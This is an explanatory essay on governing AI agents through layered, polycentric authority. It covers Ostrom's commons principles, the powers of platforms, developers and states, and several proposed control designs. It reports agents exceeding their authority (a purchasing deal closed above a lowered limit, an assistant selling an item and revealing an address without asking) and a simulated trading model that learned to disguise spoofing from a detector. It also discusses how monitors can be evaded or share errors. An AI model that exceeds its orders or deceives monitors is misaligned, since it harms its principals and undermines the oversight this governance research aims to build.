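# Layered authority over AI agents: polycentric governance and central safety control

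## AI agents, the bodies that make rules for them, and Ostrom's commons

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies and individuals now give agents tasks that involve other people's computers, money and goods. Many bodies set rules for these tasks at once: the firm that trained the model, the marketplace where the agent buys, the foundation that publishes the protocol it uses to connect, the states where they all operate, and sometimes a group of agents that has its own rules.

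One school of thought, following the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), favours polycentric authority, in which several partly independent decision-making centres take one another into account. Its members expect this to withstand failures better than a single authority would and to suit local conditions more closely. Critics answer that it leaves gaps, lets operators choose lenient rule-makers and weakens the human ability to impose safety limits. Much of the dispute is about what each rule-maker can do to an agent, and whether lessons from fisheries and irrigation canals apply to software.

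### How agents of different owners meet

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop. It turns the model's output into actions, feeds the outcomes back, and may include checkpoints that require a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and access to outside services.

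Different firms often supply these parts, which makes it harder to say who is in charge. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, nearly all of which ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products in the index, lets businesses configure agents for their own office work. HubSpot cannot foresee everything a business will use these agents for, and the business has no way to inspect the underlying model. The business is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for.

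Agents working for different principals meet because they use the same connections. The most common is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format through which a model can call outside tools. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced it in 2024. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a model without tools could only list steps, and MCP was meant to spare the user from having to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index supported MCP. Six supported a second protocol, Agent-to-Agent, which lets agents communicate with each other directly. Use of MCP has since grown quickly. The Japanese trade outlet ITmedia, in *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート* (2026), reported nearly 500 million monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits, and 98 times as many MCP tool calls by ChatGPT users in August 2026 as in January.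 The tool calls measure actual use, but downloads are a looser measure because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly.

Registries, where agents look up the tools they need, connect agents in a less visible way. Reid and colleagues describe a popular community server that hosts a tool such as a translation service. Its operator does not know which agents will connect, and the agents do not deal with one another, yet a corrupted tool on that server reaches all of them. Agents also meet in marketplaces, where one retailer's pricing software already reacts to another's many times a day. An agent ecosystem consists of many owners' agents and the tools, registries, marketplaces and protocols through which they meet.

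### Five layers of rule-making

A layer is a level at which someone makes rules for agents. The five that matter here are the agent group, the platform, the developer, the standards body and the state. They differ in their ability to write rules, check whether agents follow them, refuse access, punish breaches and shut agents down.

Agent groups have so far appeared mainly in experiments. In the simulations of *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), 30 agents running on the language model GPT-6 Luna could set up governing centres, resign from them, and join or leave the groups under them. Each agent knew the rules and saw who belonged where, but could not see whether a centre had exploited another agent. A group like this can make rules and withhold the benefits of membership, but it cannot switch a member off, because the member's program runs on a machine that somebody else controls.

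Platforms are the places where agents act, such as marketplaces, websites and cloud services that rent out computing power. A platform can write terms of use, keep logs, suspend accounts and turn away visitors it recognises, but it often fails to recognise agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

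The law can also limit a platform's power to refuse agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that shops for users. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon's complaint accused Perplexity of, among other things, disguising the agent as normal Chrome traffic. A federal judge barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026. In August an appeals court lifted the ban, in what The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may lawfully enter online platforms. The court reasoned that, under the anti-hacking statute, users, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its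 ruling in place in September. These rulings concern only a temporary ban under particular statutes, and the lawsuit continues.

Developers have more direct access to the agent. The firm that runs the model can train it to refuse certain requests, inspect what passes through its servers and cancel a customer's access. The firm that builds the finished product decides whether the customer gets a stop button. Of the 30 products in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that run on their own had no documented way to do so, and 12 either had no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they hit a limit. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence, so some products may have controls that nobody has described.

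A standards body has far fewer powers. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which looks after MCP, reported 305 member organisations in October 2026, less than a year after its launch. It can publish new versions of the protocol, and since September it has offered an examination on it. The software that follows the protocol runs on other people's machines, so publishing the rules doesn't let the foundation see the traffic or switch the software off.

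States can do all five things, at least on their own territory. They legislate, demand records, fine, imprison and order shutdowns, and their courts decide how far the other layers may go, as happened in Amazon's case. But a state acts on agents through people and firms. Dismissal and liability have no effect on a program, as Reid and colleagues observe, so any penalty must fall on the principal or a supplier, whom the authorities must first identify.

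### Common-pool resources and the eight principles

Ostrom's work began with groundwater in California. A groundwater basin is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep people from using it and that nobody else can have what one person takes. Fisheries, forests and irrigation systems are also common-pool resources. A weather forecast is not, because one person's use leaves no less for others.

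In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that the users of such a resource were trapped into overusing it. On a pasture open to all, each herder gains the full value of one more animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds animals until the grass is gone. Many readers concluded that only a government or a private owner could save the pasture. Ostrom objected that Hardin had described open access, a resource without rules, whereas many real commons have members, rules and penalties. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on the same distinction when it treats AI governance as a design problem with remedies besides enclosure and top-down regulation.

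Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other commons. Some groups had failed, and others had kept their resource in good condition for a very long time without an outside authority running it. She first looked for the particular rules that went with success. There were too many. The team recorded 27 types of rule about who may enter and 112 about who may take what, and the ones that worked in one place failed in another. So she moved to a more general level and in 1990 published eight "design principles" that the lasting arrangements tended to share. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies them to AI, lists them in similar terms:

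1. **Clear boundaries:** everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. **Fit with local conditions:** the rules suit the place, and costs are in proportion to benefits.
3. **Collective choice:** most of the people under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring:** those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. **Graduated sanctions:** a first breach brings a light penalty and repeated breaches bring heavier ones.
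6. **Conflict resolution:** users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. **Recognition of rights:** the government accepts that users may make their own rules.
8. **Nested enterprises:** where the resource is part of a larger system, rule-making takes place in several layers, the smaller inside the larger.

Ostrom did not claim that fishers had these principles in mind, and she later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better name. She also accepted that users sometimes fail. When people do not know one another and cannot communicate, they overuse the resource much as Hardin predicted.

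Agents can have the same problem. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a daily allowance of paid calls to an online service. No agent has a reason to limit its own calls, so the allowance runs out early and every task stalls, including those that needed few calls. A group with boundaries, quotas and penalties might prevent this. However, two of Ostrom's principles are hard to apply to software. Boundaries require members who stay identifiable, but on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals. Graduated sanctions require offenders to stay in the group under the same name, which agents may not do.

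The harm also falls on different people. Fishers who ruin their fishery lose their own living, which gives them a strong reason to make rules that work. When pricing agents settle on high prices, their principals profit and shoppers pay more. Such a group could satisfy most of the eight principles and govern itself very well at the expense of everyone outside it.

### Central safety control

Harm to outsiders is one reason critics of layered authority want a limit that no group can opt out of. Central safety control is the ability of an identifiable human authority to set a limit that binds every agent in an ecosystem, and to enforce it. A voluntary code does not meet this definition because nobody can enforce the code. A marketplace's ban on a misbehaving agent does not meet it either, because the agent can still trade in another marketplace.

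Central safety control does not, however, require a single governing body. A national ministry in charge of everything to do with AI would still have no control over an agent on a foreign server, but several bodies acting together might have the capacity that each lacks. Reid and colleagues mention civil aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. Something similar is at least imaginable for agents. If the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini agreed to withdraw service on a common signal, most of the 30 products in the index would stop. Agents on other models would keep running, including those from Chinese developers that use their own models, and the arrangement would count as central safety control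 only if it were clear who was entitled to give the signal.

Central safety control is an ordinary management task inside a company that owns all the agents concerned. Organisations that share a platform can establish some of it by agreement. Reid and colleagues found no party on the open internet with the standing to enforce a shutdown across deployments. As of August 2026, no standards body had brought the operators together to arrange a halt across platforms, and it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.

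### A purchasing agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent is built on a developer's language model and runs on computers rented from a cloud provider. It reaches suppliers in the company's own country and a neighbouring one through an open protocol and an online marketplace. It also belongs to a group of buying agents from several firms, and the group has its own rules about who orders what. The agent then starts placing orders that nobody at the company authorised.

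Much of this is already in use. Agents negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Walmart uses such agents within set limits, though Reid and colleagues note that the supplier on the other side is still a person. They also found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, so the buying group is the most speculative part of the example.

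Unauthorised orders can occur without hacking. In a case Reid and colleagues work through, a manager authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Private users may have met the same problem on a smaller scale. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* (2026) reports one man's claim that, without asking him, Meta's assistant agreed to sell his keyboard for $10 and gave the buyer his home address. The story rests on his account and screenshots.

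For the purchasing agent, the powers are spread as follows. The entries assume ordinary commercial arrangements, and a contract could change several of them.

| Who | Can see it? | Can forbid it? | Can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company (principal) | Yes, if someone checks the orders | Yes | Yes, if its stop control works |
| Buying group | Only what members share | Yes, for members | No, it can only expel the agent |
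| Marketplace | Its own orders only | Yes, on its own site | Only on its own site |
| Cloud provider | Activity, hardly its meaning | Yes, by contract | Yes, on its own machines |
| Model developer | Requests to its model | Yes, by terms of use | Yes, while the agent needs its model |
| Standards body | No | Only by changing the protocol | No |
| The two states | Usually after a complaint | Yes, each on its territory | By order to a firm within reach |

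Only the company can tell that the orders are unauthorised. To the marketplace, they look like purchases by a known customer with valid credentials. The cloud provider and the developer could halt the agent within minutes, but they have little reason to suspect anything. Even if the developer cuts the agent off, this may not last, because nine of the 30 products in the index let customers choose among models from different providers.

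Better records would help settle the dispute afterwards. Google's Agent Payments Protocol produces records that can show what information each participant had in a disputed transaction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that these records are no help when the agent buys something its owner did not approve. Switching off the agent does not cancel an order. Once a supplier in the neighbouring country has accepted it and shipped the parts, the company needs that supplier's consent, the marketplace's dispute procedure or a court to undo the deal.

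## What polycentric and nested authority mean

Several bodies have some power over the purchasing agent. Whether their authority is polycentric also depends on how they deal with one another. The meaning of "polycentric" has shifted since political scientists first applied it to American cities.

### From city government to irrigation canals

Around 1960, a large American metropolitan area had no single government; federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts each governed part of what went on there. Reformers thought this wasteful and wanted to merge the units into larger ones. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) doubted that merging would help. They reported that critics called the existing arrangement "organized chaos". The reformers' ideal, a single dominant centre, was sometimes called "Gargantua".

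The three men proposed to treat the metropolis as a polycentric political system, one with many formally independent centres of decision-making. These centres could work together as a system if they took each other into account when competing, made contracts and joint arrangements, and had somewhere to take their disputes. A small city does not need its own crime laboratory if it can pay a larger neighbour to do the work. Other problems are too large for a small city to handle alone. Pasadena could do little about its smog because too much of the area where it formed lay outside the city's boundaries.

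In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) responded to the charge that polycentric systems are chaotic. He argued that a truly chaotic arrangement would not last, so some order must lie beneath the apparent confusion. But lasting does not show that an arrangement works well, because it can also last when it suits the officials who run it and serves residents badly. Ostrom did not claim that every polycentric system was efficient. He thought efficiency depended on whether each unit's territory matched the area its service affected, whether units cooperated when each would gain, and whether they had a way to settle conflicts.

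He also admitted a serious omission in the 1961 article, which had neglected the general rules under which the units dealt with one another. These rules were central for Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher from whom the word "polycentric" came. In *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), Polanyi wrote that social tasks could be organised through a directed order, in which a superior tells subordinates what to do, or a polycentric order, in which many independent parties adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Vincent Ostrom adopted this idea and contrasted it with a monocentric system, in which a single office has the final monopoly of legitimate force. He accepted that real systems mix the two. A company that commands its own fleet of agents can be one centre in a wider polycentric system.

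Elinor Ostrom (1990) extended the idea to shared resources in *Governing the Commons*. Her eighth design principle is nested enterprises, and her irrigation cases show how these can divide the work.

Where farmers take turns using water, the one whose turn is ending wants to continue, and the next wants to start early. Each watches the other, so the turn changes hands on time. In the Spanish *huertas*, irrigated farming districts where water is very scarce, guards look for rule-breaking and keep part of the fines. The irrigators can dismiss lazy guards, and centuries-old courts decide disputes. Government officials do not take part in daily enforcement, but they must accept the irrigators' right to make rules. Elinor Ostrom warned that local rules become very hard to maintain if officials presume that only they have this right.

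Nested authority is polycentric authority in which smaller rule-making bodies work inside larger ones that recognise and back them. Each tier decides what it is able to judge. In an irrigation system, a neighbour can see whether a farmer stops drawing water on time, but judging whether the whole canal takes too much from the river requires a body with authority over all the canals. Elinor Ostrom sometimes used "nested" and "polycentric" interchangeably, but authority can also be polycentric when its centres are side by side, as with neighbouring cities.

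### Carlisle and Gruby's model

By the 2010s, scholars were crediting polycentric governance with many advantages while defining it in different ways. Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby tried to clarify the concept in a 2019 *Policy Studies Journal* article, which is also a chapter of Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*. Their model separates what makes a system polycentric from what makes it work well.

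A system is polycentric if it has multiple, overlapping decision-making centres with some autonomy, and these centres take account of one another through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution. A decision-making centre is a body with considerable independence to make rules in some field. It need not be public. The "harbor gangs" of Maine lobster fishers, who enforce unwritten rules about who may fish where, count as centres, but an organisation that only gives money or technical advice does not. Autonomy in practice matters more than formal autonomy, because a government can declare a local body independent and still steer it through grants and reporting duties. Carlisle acknowledges that how much autonomy is enough remains an open question.

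Commons scholars claim three main benefits for such systems: they adapt better to change, fit local conditions more closely, and reduce risk because other centres remain when one fails. Carlisle and Gruby list seven further conditions that make these benefits more likely. The examples for agents in the table are illustrations and not part of their model.

| Condition | Benefit it supports most directly | An example for agents |
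|---|---|---|
| Centres use different rules | Adaptation, fit, lower risk | Marketplaces try different limits on automatic purchases |
| Centres exist at several levels and across borders | Fit, lower risk | A joint body handles agents that trade in two countries |
| A centre's authority reaches as far as the problem | Fit | One body can deal with both the buyer and the foreign supplier |
| General rules apply throughout the system | Adaptation | The law settles who is liable for an agent's order |
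| Centres have ways to deliberate and learn from each other | Adaptation, fit | Platforms exchange reports of incidents |
| People can hold decision-makers to account | Adaptation | An injured customer can find out who admitted the agent |
| Several formal and informal ways exist to settle disputes | Adaptation | Parties can use a refund procedure, a mediator or a court |

Accountability is especially hard to secure. Overlapping duties provide a reserve when one centre fails, but they can also give every centre an excuse to do nothing. Carlisle cites a study of infectious-disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same duties. Citizens did not know whom to blame, and each body had reason to leave the work to the others.

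### Telling polycentric authority from its neighbours

People often call any arrangement with more than one office "polycentric". Five other terms describe different arrangements, and one question helps distinguish each from polycentric authority.

Decentralisation means that a central body hands tasks to lower ones. A ministry may let its regional offices grant licences, and an AI developer may let business customers set an agent's spending limit. If the central body can take the power back whenever it likes, the lower body has discretion but little autonomy.

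A federation may consist only of territorial governments nested inside one another, such as towns inside provinces inside a nation. A polycentric system also has rule-makers whose authority crosses territorial lines, such as an agency that manages a river through several states, and private associations may make rules in it too. The two can overlap, and Vincent Ostrom thought that American federalism, combined with the separation of powers, met the definition of polycentricity.

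In a hierarchy, one office can overrule all the others on any subject. Nested bodies may have no such office, even if they look like a hierarchy on an organisation chart. For example, the guard who monitors irrigation in a Spanish *huerta* answers to the farmers he watches, not to a water ministry.

Fragmentation is harder to recognise, because a fragmented system and a polycentric one may contain the same bodies. The two differ in whether the other centres would notice and respond if one of them changed its rules. Michael McGinnis, a colleague of the Ostroms at Indiana University, gives American health care as an example of a fragmented system. In his working draft *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance* (McGinnis 2015), he explains that he would call such systems "proto-polycentric".

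Polanyi's general system of rules separates a polycentric order from a free-for-all like Hardin's open pasture, where everyone is independent and no rule binds them. The two can be told apart by whether, when two parties clash, a rule applies to both and somebody can enforce it.

### Whether the concept explains anything

By the time Carlisle and Gruby were writing, some specialists had lost patience with the term. In a 2017 UC Davis blog post, *Polycentric Governance*, subtitled "A Concept Searching for a Theory", a policy scholar observes that nearly every field of policy already has many overlapping authorities. If everything is polycentric and polycentricity is always good, there is nothing to compare it with.

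The complaint grew out of research on what the post calls negative institutional externalities, which occur when a decision in one forum makes matters worse in another. At a conference in 2017, a commentator asked how a system with many centres could be superior if adding a new one did such damage. One possible answer is that the damage should be kept as low as possible. Another is that it is acceptable where the old forums are failing and new ones are needed. New forums might also stop the people who dominate the old ones from monopolising decisions. According to UC Davis, the literature had no theory of how much polycentricity, or what type, would be useful in which circumstances.

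The post also points out that the 1961 article was about towns competing side by side, while later writers applied the word "polycentric" to levels of government, from the village to the United Nations. One of the article's hypotheses was that residents would move to the town whose services and taxes they preferred. That hypothesis is hard to apply to levels of government, because a dissatisfied resident can leave one town for another but cannot move out of the national level into the municipal one.

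McGinnis criticises the definition. His 2015 draft distils five characteristics from the Ostroms' writings: several centres of authority, overlapping responsibilities, a shared system of law or norms, varied interaction, and an orderly pattern that results. He then removes the orderly pattern, because including it would make the claim that polycentric systems produce order true by definition. The 1961 article had called it "an empirical question" whether formally independent centres would form a system, and McGinnis concludes that nobody can presume order. The following year, however, McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, restored order and efficient scale as parts of an ideal. He added six ways in which real systems fall short of it, including unequal power, failures of coordination and a bias towards small changes. Readers who see the claim that polycentric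 governance "works" therefore have to check whether the author means the structure or the ideal.

Defenders reply that the critics judge a description as if it were a theory. In *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*, Andreas Thiel (2017) reviewed 36 papers on environmental governance and distinguished several uses of "polycentricity": to describe a structure, to state what a good system needs, to explain why some systems perform better than others, and to provide a framework for research. Although most countries are polycentric in the descriptive sense, the explanatory use still has content, because one can predict that centres without enforceable general rules will perform worse than centres with them. Thiel concedes that scholars struggle to measure polycentricity and that evidence has not fully confirmed the normative theory.

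Carlisle and Gruby's list of conditions strengthens this reply because it shows where a system might fail. When they applied it to a reef fishery in Palau, they identified particular deficiencies. But they do not say which conditions are necessary and which are merely helpful, so a defender can blame almost any failure on whichever condition was missing. For now, the list is more useful for finding faults in an existing system than for predicting whether a new one will succeed.

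### Three hard cases

Suppose that fifty agent marketplaces rent their computers from one cloud provider. Each marketplace decides which agents to admit, what they may sell and when to ban them. If the provider does not interfere, the marketplaces are fifty separate centres of authority over trading rules. The provider is the only centre of authority over whether a marketplace can operate at all. If it starts requiring the same identity check from every marketplace, they lose some autonomy over admission, although each still publishes its own terms of use. The definition of polycentric authority therefore has to be applied separately to each kind of decision. Having fifty marketplaces also does not protect against an outage at the provider, which would disable all their safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

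If a thousand agents are built on one model and each works for a different principal, most of them are not centres of authority, because they carry out instructions and make no rules. The case is harder when the agents do make rules, like those in *The Delegation Dilemma*, which all ran on the same model. Such centres can compete, quarrel and lose members, so they may well have both of Carlisle and Gruby's attributes. It is less clear that they meet the condition that centres use different rules. Agents with the same training may write similar rules and overlook the same dangers, and having many groups adds no protection against a fraud that all of them miss. Their principals' instructions and the information each agent has would make their rules differ, but only measurement could show by how much.

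In the third case, a marketplace, a developer and a foreign regulator each publish rules for shopping agents without reading the others' rules. The rules overlap, and an agent may be unable to obey them all. McGinnis's structural definition could count this arrangement as polycentric if the three shared a framework of law or norms, but Carlisle and Gruby's would not, because none of the three takes account of the others. Their stricter test is better for judging how agents are governed, because much of the promised benefit depends on rule-makers taking account of each other. A marketplace can't learn from another's ban if it never hears of the ban or the reason for it. Opponents can still meet this test. Amazon and Perplexity are fighting in court, and each has had to study closely what the other does.

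### How polycentric the agent ecosystem is today

The agent ecosystem comes closest to polycentric authority in how agents connect and gain access. Competitors belong to the foundation that looks after the Model Context Protocol. When a platform and an agent's supplier disagree about access, they can take the dispute to a court whose decision binds both. These are examples of what Carlisle and Gruby mean by cooperation and conflict resolution, although the law on agents is unsettled.

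Efforts to monitor and stop agents are mostly fragmented. A marketplace can hardly take account of a developer it cannot identify, and few agents give websites a stable identifier. On the open internet, no one's authority covers the whole problem. The many agent products are also less varied than they seem, because most depend on the same few families of models.

Nesting is weakest at the lowest level, among groups of agents. States enforce the contracts of developers and platforms, but larger bodies have little reason yet to recognise the rules of agent groups. A *huerta* guard can impose a fine because the farmers accept his authority and a court can back him if one of them objects. A buying group that expels the purchasing agent has no such support unless the firms behind the group have signed a contract, and the agent can keep ordering from the same suppliers.

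## Proposals for governing agents in layers

Several designs published in 2025 and 2026 would bring more order to the agent ecosystem. All of them spread control over several levels, which may be bodies with authority, sets of safeguards or, in one design, resources such as data and electricity. The designs are easier to compare by asking who makes a rule, who enforces it, and whose decision prevails when two levels disagree.

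### How controls move out of an organisation's reach

In a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer that uses its own agents to process claims can set their permissions, read their logs and change the software they share. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

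Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with common rules. The organisations may negotiate these rules, or a mediating party such as a marketplace operator may set them. Each organisation still governs its own agents but has no direct power over the other agents, whose owners may want different things.

In open environments, no single body governs all the agents. An organisation should distrust unknown agents by default, and contain and verify every interaction. It can either confine its agent to a narrow task or let a general-purpose agent take part in what Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, where participants voluntarily adopt common standards and build the infrastructure to support them.

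One of their examples shows how a simple control gets harder to apply from tier to tier. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as ordinary text to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket departing from the wrong airport. The remedy is a form with fixed fields, so that the booking agent stops and asks if the departure airport is blank.

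Inside one company, engineers can require the form. If the booking agent belonged to a travel firm, the two firms would have to agree on the fields, and each would depend on the other to fill them in correctly. On the open internet, the company could refuse to deal with agents that did not use the form, but it could not make anyone adopt it. Similarly, a company can use different models for the agents that check each other's work, so that they do not all miss the same errors, but it cannot choose which models strangers' agents use.

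An organisation can also change tier without noticing. A customer-service system built for people seems to fall under singular governance, but once a customer sends an agent to use it, it includes one that the organisation does not control.

When a vendor runs the model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the organisation as jointly deploying one agent. This keeps the tiers simple but overlooks the different powers the two have. A business that configures HubSpot's agents, for example, is in the innermost tier but cannot inspect the model.

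Reid and colleagues map who could apply each control, but deliberately do not prescribe controls or recommend policy. The map is most useful for showing an organisation which controls are beyond its own power. Its outer tiers are based on less existing practice.

### Controls built into a market

A more ambitious approach is to design the environment in which agents meet. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose having agents trade inside a controlled market, protected by four sets of safeguards. They think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first arise from many specialised agents working together. Testing single agents would miss this risk, and no developer could test the combined system before release because nobody would have built it on purpose.

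Most of the control comes from the market's own rules. To enter, an agent needs a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner, which someone would first have to issue. It must deposit a bond before accepting a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. Agents also pay fees for harm they cause others. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database pays a high fee if 95% of the text repeats what is already there, because the duplicates make searches worse for everyone. At signs of trouble, such as a sudden surge in transactions, circuit breakers slow particular agents or, in the extreme case, pause all non-essential activity.

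To meet minimum standards, the agents themselves must resist manipulation and allow authorised overseers to stop both them and any work they have delegated to other agents. The third safeguard is monitoring by several independent human overseers, who would have the authority to investigate and intervene, and software to help them. They would keep some of their warning thresholds secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them. Finally, the law outside the market would provide for liability, insurance and international agreements that leave no safe haven for dangerous agents.

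This comes close to cumulative approval, in which an action must pass every layer. Tomašev and colleagues call it defence in depth and say it depends on the safeguards failing for largely unrelated reasons. That is doubtful when AI systems do the checking. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An AI overseer could therefore make the same mistake as the agent it is checking and fail to catch it.

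It is also unclear who would set up such a market and make agents use it. In finance, at least, regulators already have legal powers over the firms involved. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a chain of "regulatory blocks", pieces of software that range from fixed rules to agents. A block beside each trading model could slow or isolate it within milliseconds. The firm's own blocks would combine data from all its models and turn a policy, such as a maximum daily loss, into checks that the local blocks carry out. Regulators would run blocks that search anonymised data from many firms for patterns that no single firm can see. They could also issue updates that the firms' systems would have to enforce. Independent auditors would run a fourth set of blocks.

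Kurshan and colleagues use the example of spoofing, which means trying to move the price by placing orders one intends to cancel. In a simulated market, a trading agent whose only task was to make a profit discovered spoofing. In another simulation, a model learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate trading. Researchers then trained it against a detector, and it eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. Kurshan and colleagues would put such a detector beside each model. A second, firm-level detector would look for agents that spoof together, and a third would compare firms and alert a human investigator.

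Kurshan and colleagues claim that the case shows layered controls quarantining harmful behaviour in real time, but their evidence does not fully support this. They did not run the layers together, and the simulations came from earlier studies of single detectors and training methods. It has not been tested whether a regulator's block would catch spoofing that the firm's block had missed.

### Looking for missing institutions

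The open internet has no financial regulator to build on, so *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) asks which institutions a society of agents would need and which of them already exist. Ruan bases the list on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into four to get sixteen institutions, including a legislature, a court and a body that introduces new agents to the society's norms. Ruan considered Ostrom's framework but set it aside, arguing that it deals with particular configurations of rules and offers no systematic check for gaps. Some summaries of the field nonetheless group this work with Ostrom's.

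The check was applied to OpenClaw, an open-source system for building agents, together with its marketplace for add-on skills and the social network Moltbook. Ruan asked four yes-or-no questions about each institution:

| Question | Institutions with a "yes" (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Does it have the technical means? | 9 |
| Does it actively do its job? | 3 |
| Does it coordinate with the other institutions? | 0 |
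| Does it rest on stated principles? | 0 |

That makes 12 out of 64, or 19%. The ecosystem had wallets, payment systems and identity tools, but hardly any institutions that used them to govern. After attackers placed 1,184 malicious skills in the marketplace, OpenClaw added the malware scanner VirusTotal and hid suspicious skills. Ruan found no procedure for appealing if a skill was wrongly hidden.

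Two trained researchers scored the questions separately and mostly agreed. They could count only what was publicly documented by March 2026, and some entries were close calls. Ruan's discussion of the method gives the legislature no points, while the results give it one for MoltDAO, an experimental project in which people and agents vote on proposals. The total ranged from 17% under stricter scoring to 30% under more generous scoring. The main pattern, that tools had developed much faster than institutions, holds across that range.

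A low score shows how far OpenClaw is from Parsons' scheme, but not that it is badly governed. Ruan accepts that no one has shown that a society of agents needs all sixteen institutions. Ruan also works at the NetX Foundation, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) maps an architecture called NetX onto the same four functions, so the checklist comes from someone with ties to one of the proposed solutions.

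*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies Ostrom's eight principles to five resources: data, computing power, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. It uses "layers" to mean these resources, not levels of authority, which it nests according to Ostrom's eighth principle. The case for treating data as a commons rests on the limited time of the people who clean a dataset, document it and defend its licence, since copying the dataset leaves no less of it for others.

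Pairing each of five resources with each of eight principles gives forty combinations to check for strengths and weaknesses. A health consortium that trains a shared model while each member keeps its own records tends to have clear membership and good monitoring and to give its members a say, but its penalties tend to be weak. A public computing facility monitors its use well but gives users little influence over the rules. Such arrangements already exist, unlike most of Ruan's institutions.

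They can also be fragile when they cover only one resource. A community may share an open model but still have to run it on a company's computers. Governing agents this way is also limited because looking after a dataset gives a group no authority over what an agent later does with a model trained on it.

### When layers disagree

As a test, suppose the marketplace suspends the purchasing agent because its orders look suspicious, but the company has checked them and wants the agent to continue.

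In Reid and colleagues' scheme, the marketplace is a federated environment, so the agreement the company accepted when it joined would normally determine the outcome. In an open environment, the company could send the agent to another site. This is alternative approval, in which permission from any one rule-maker is enough, so the marketplace's decision would have little effect.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the market halt the agent and refer the case for analysis, with a safe way to resume if the halt proves unwarranted. They give several independent overseers the authority to intervene, but do not settle what happens if one clears the agent and another objects. They also do not rank the market's rules against those of an outside regulator.

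Kurshan and colleagues propose the clearest chain of command, in which a regulator's mandatory update binds the firm and the firm's policy binds the model. Two regulators can still issue incompatible updates, so they propose giving a model different blocks for different jurisdictions. This works when each transaction falls under one jurisdiction, but the design has no rule for deciding which update prevails when a transaction falls under two.

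Ruan ranks functions instead of offices. Basic values limit the community's norms, the norms limit political decisions, and those decisions limit what agents may do in the market. A court would hear the company's complaint and build up precedents, but the ranking has no force until somebody writes the constitution and the marketplace accepts the court. Ruan warns that building only some of the institutions could do harm. For example, a society with membership rules but no court could exclude agents and leave them no way to appeal.

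The comparison below also covers the power to halt agents, which is weakest where no one has authority over all of them.

| Design | What forms the layers | Source of authority | Treatment of conflict | Power to halt | Built or tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Three tiers of common governance | Ownership; then a shared agreement; then voluntary standards | The owner or the agreement decides; no common arbiter in the open tier | Over every agent only in the singular tier | A scheme for analysis; companies already run systems in the singular tier |
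| Tomašev and colleagues | Market rules, agent standards, monitoring, outside law | Market designers, overseers and states | AI judges assess contracts; no ranking of layers | Circuit breakers and authorised overseers, inside the market | Not as a whole; many measures need further development |
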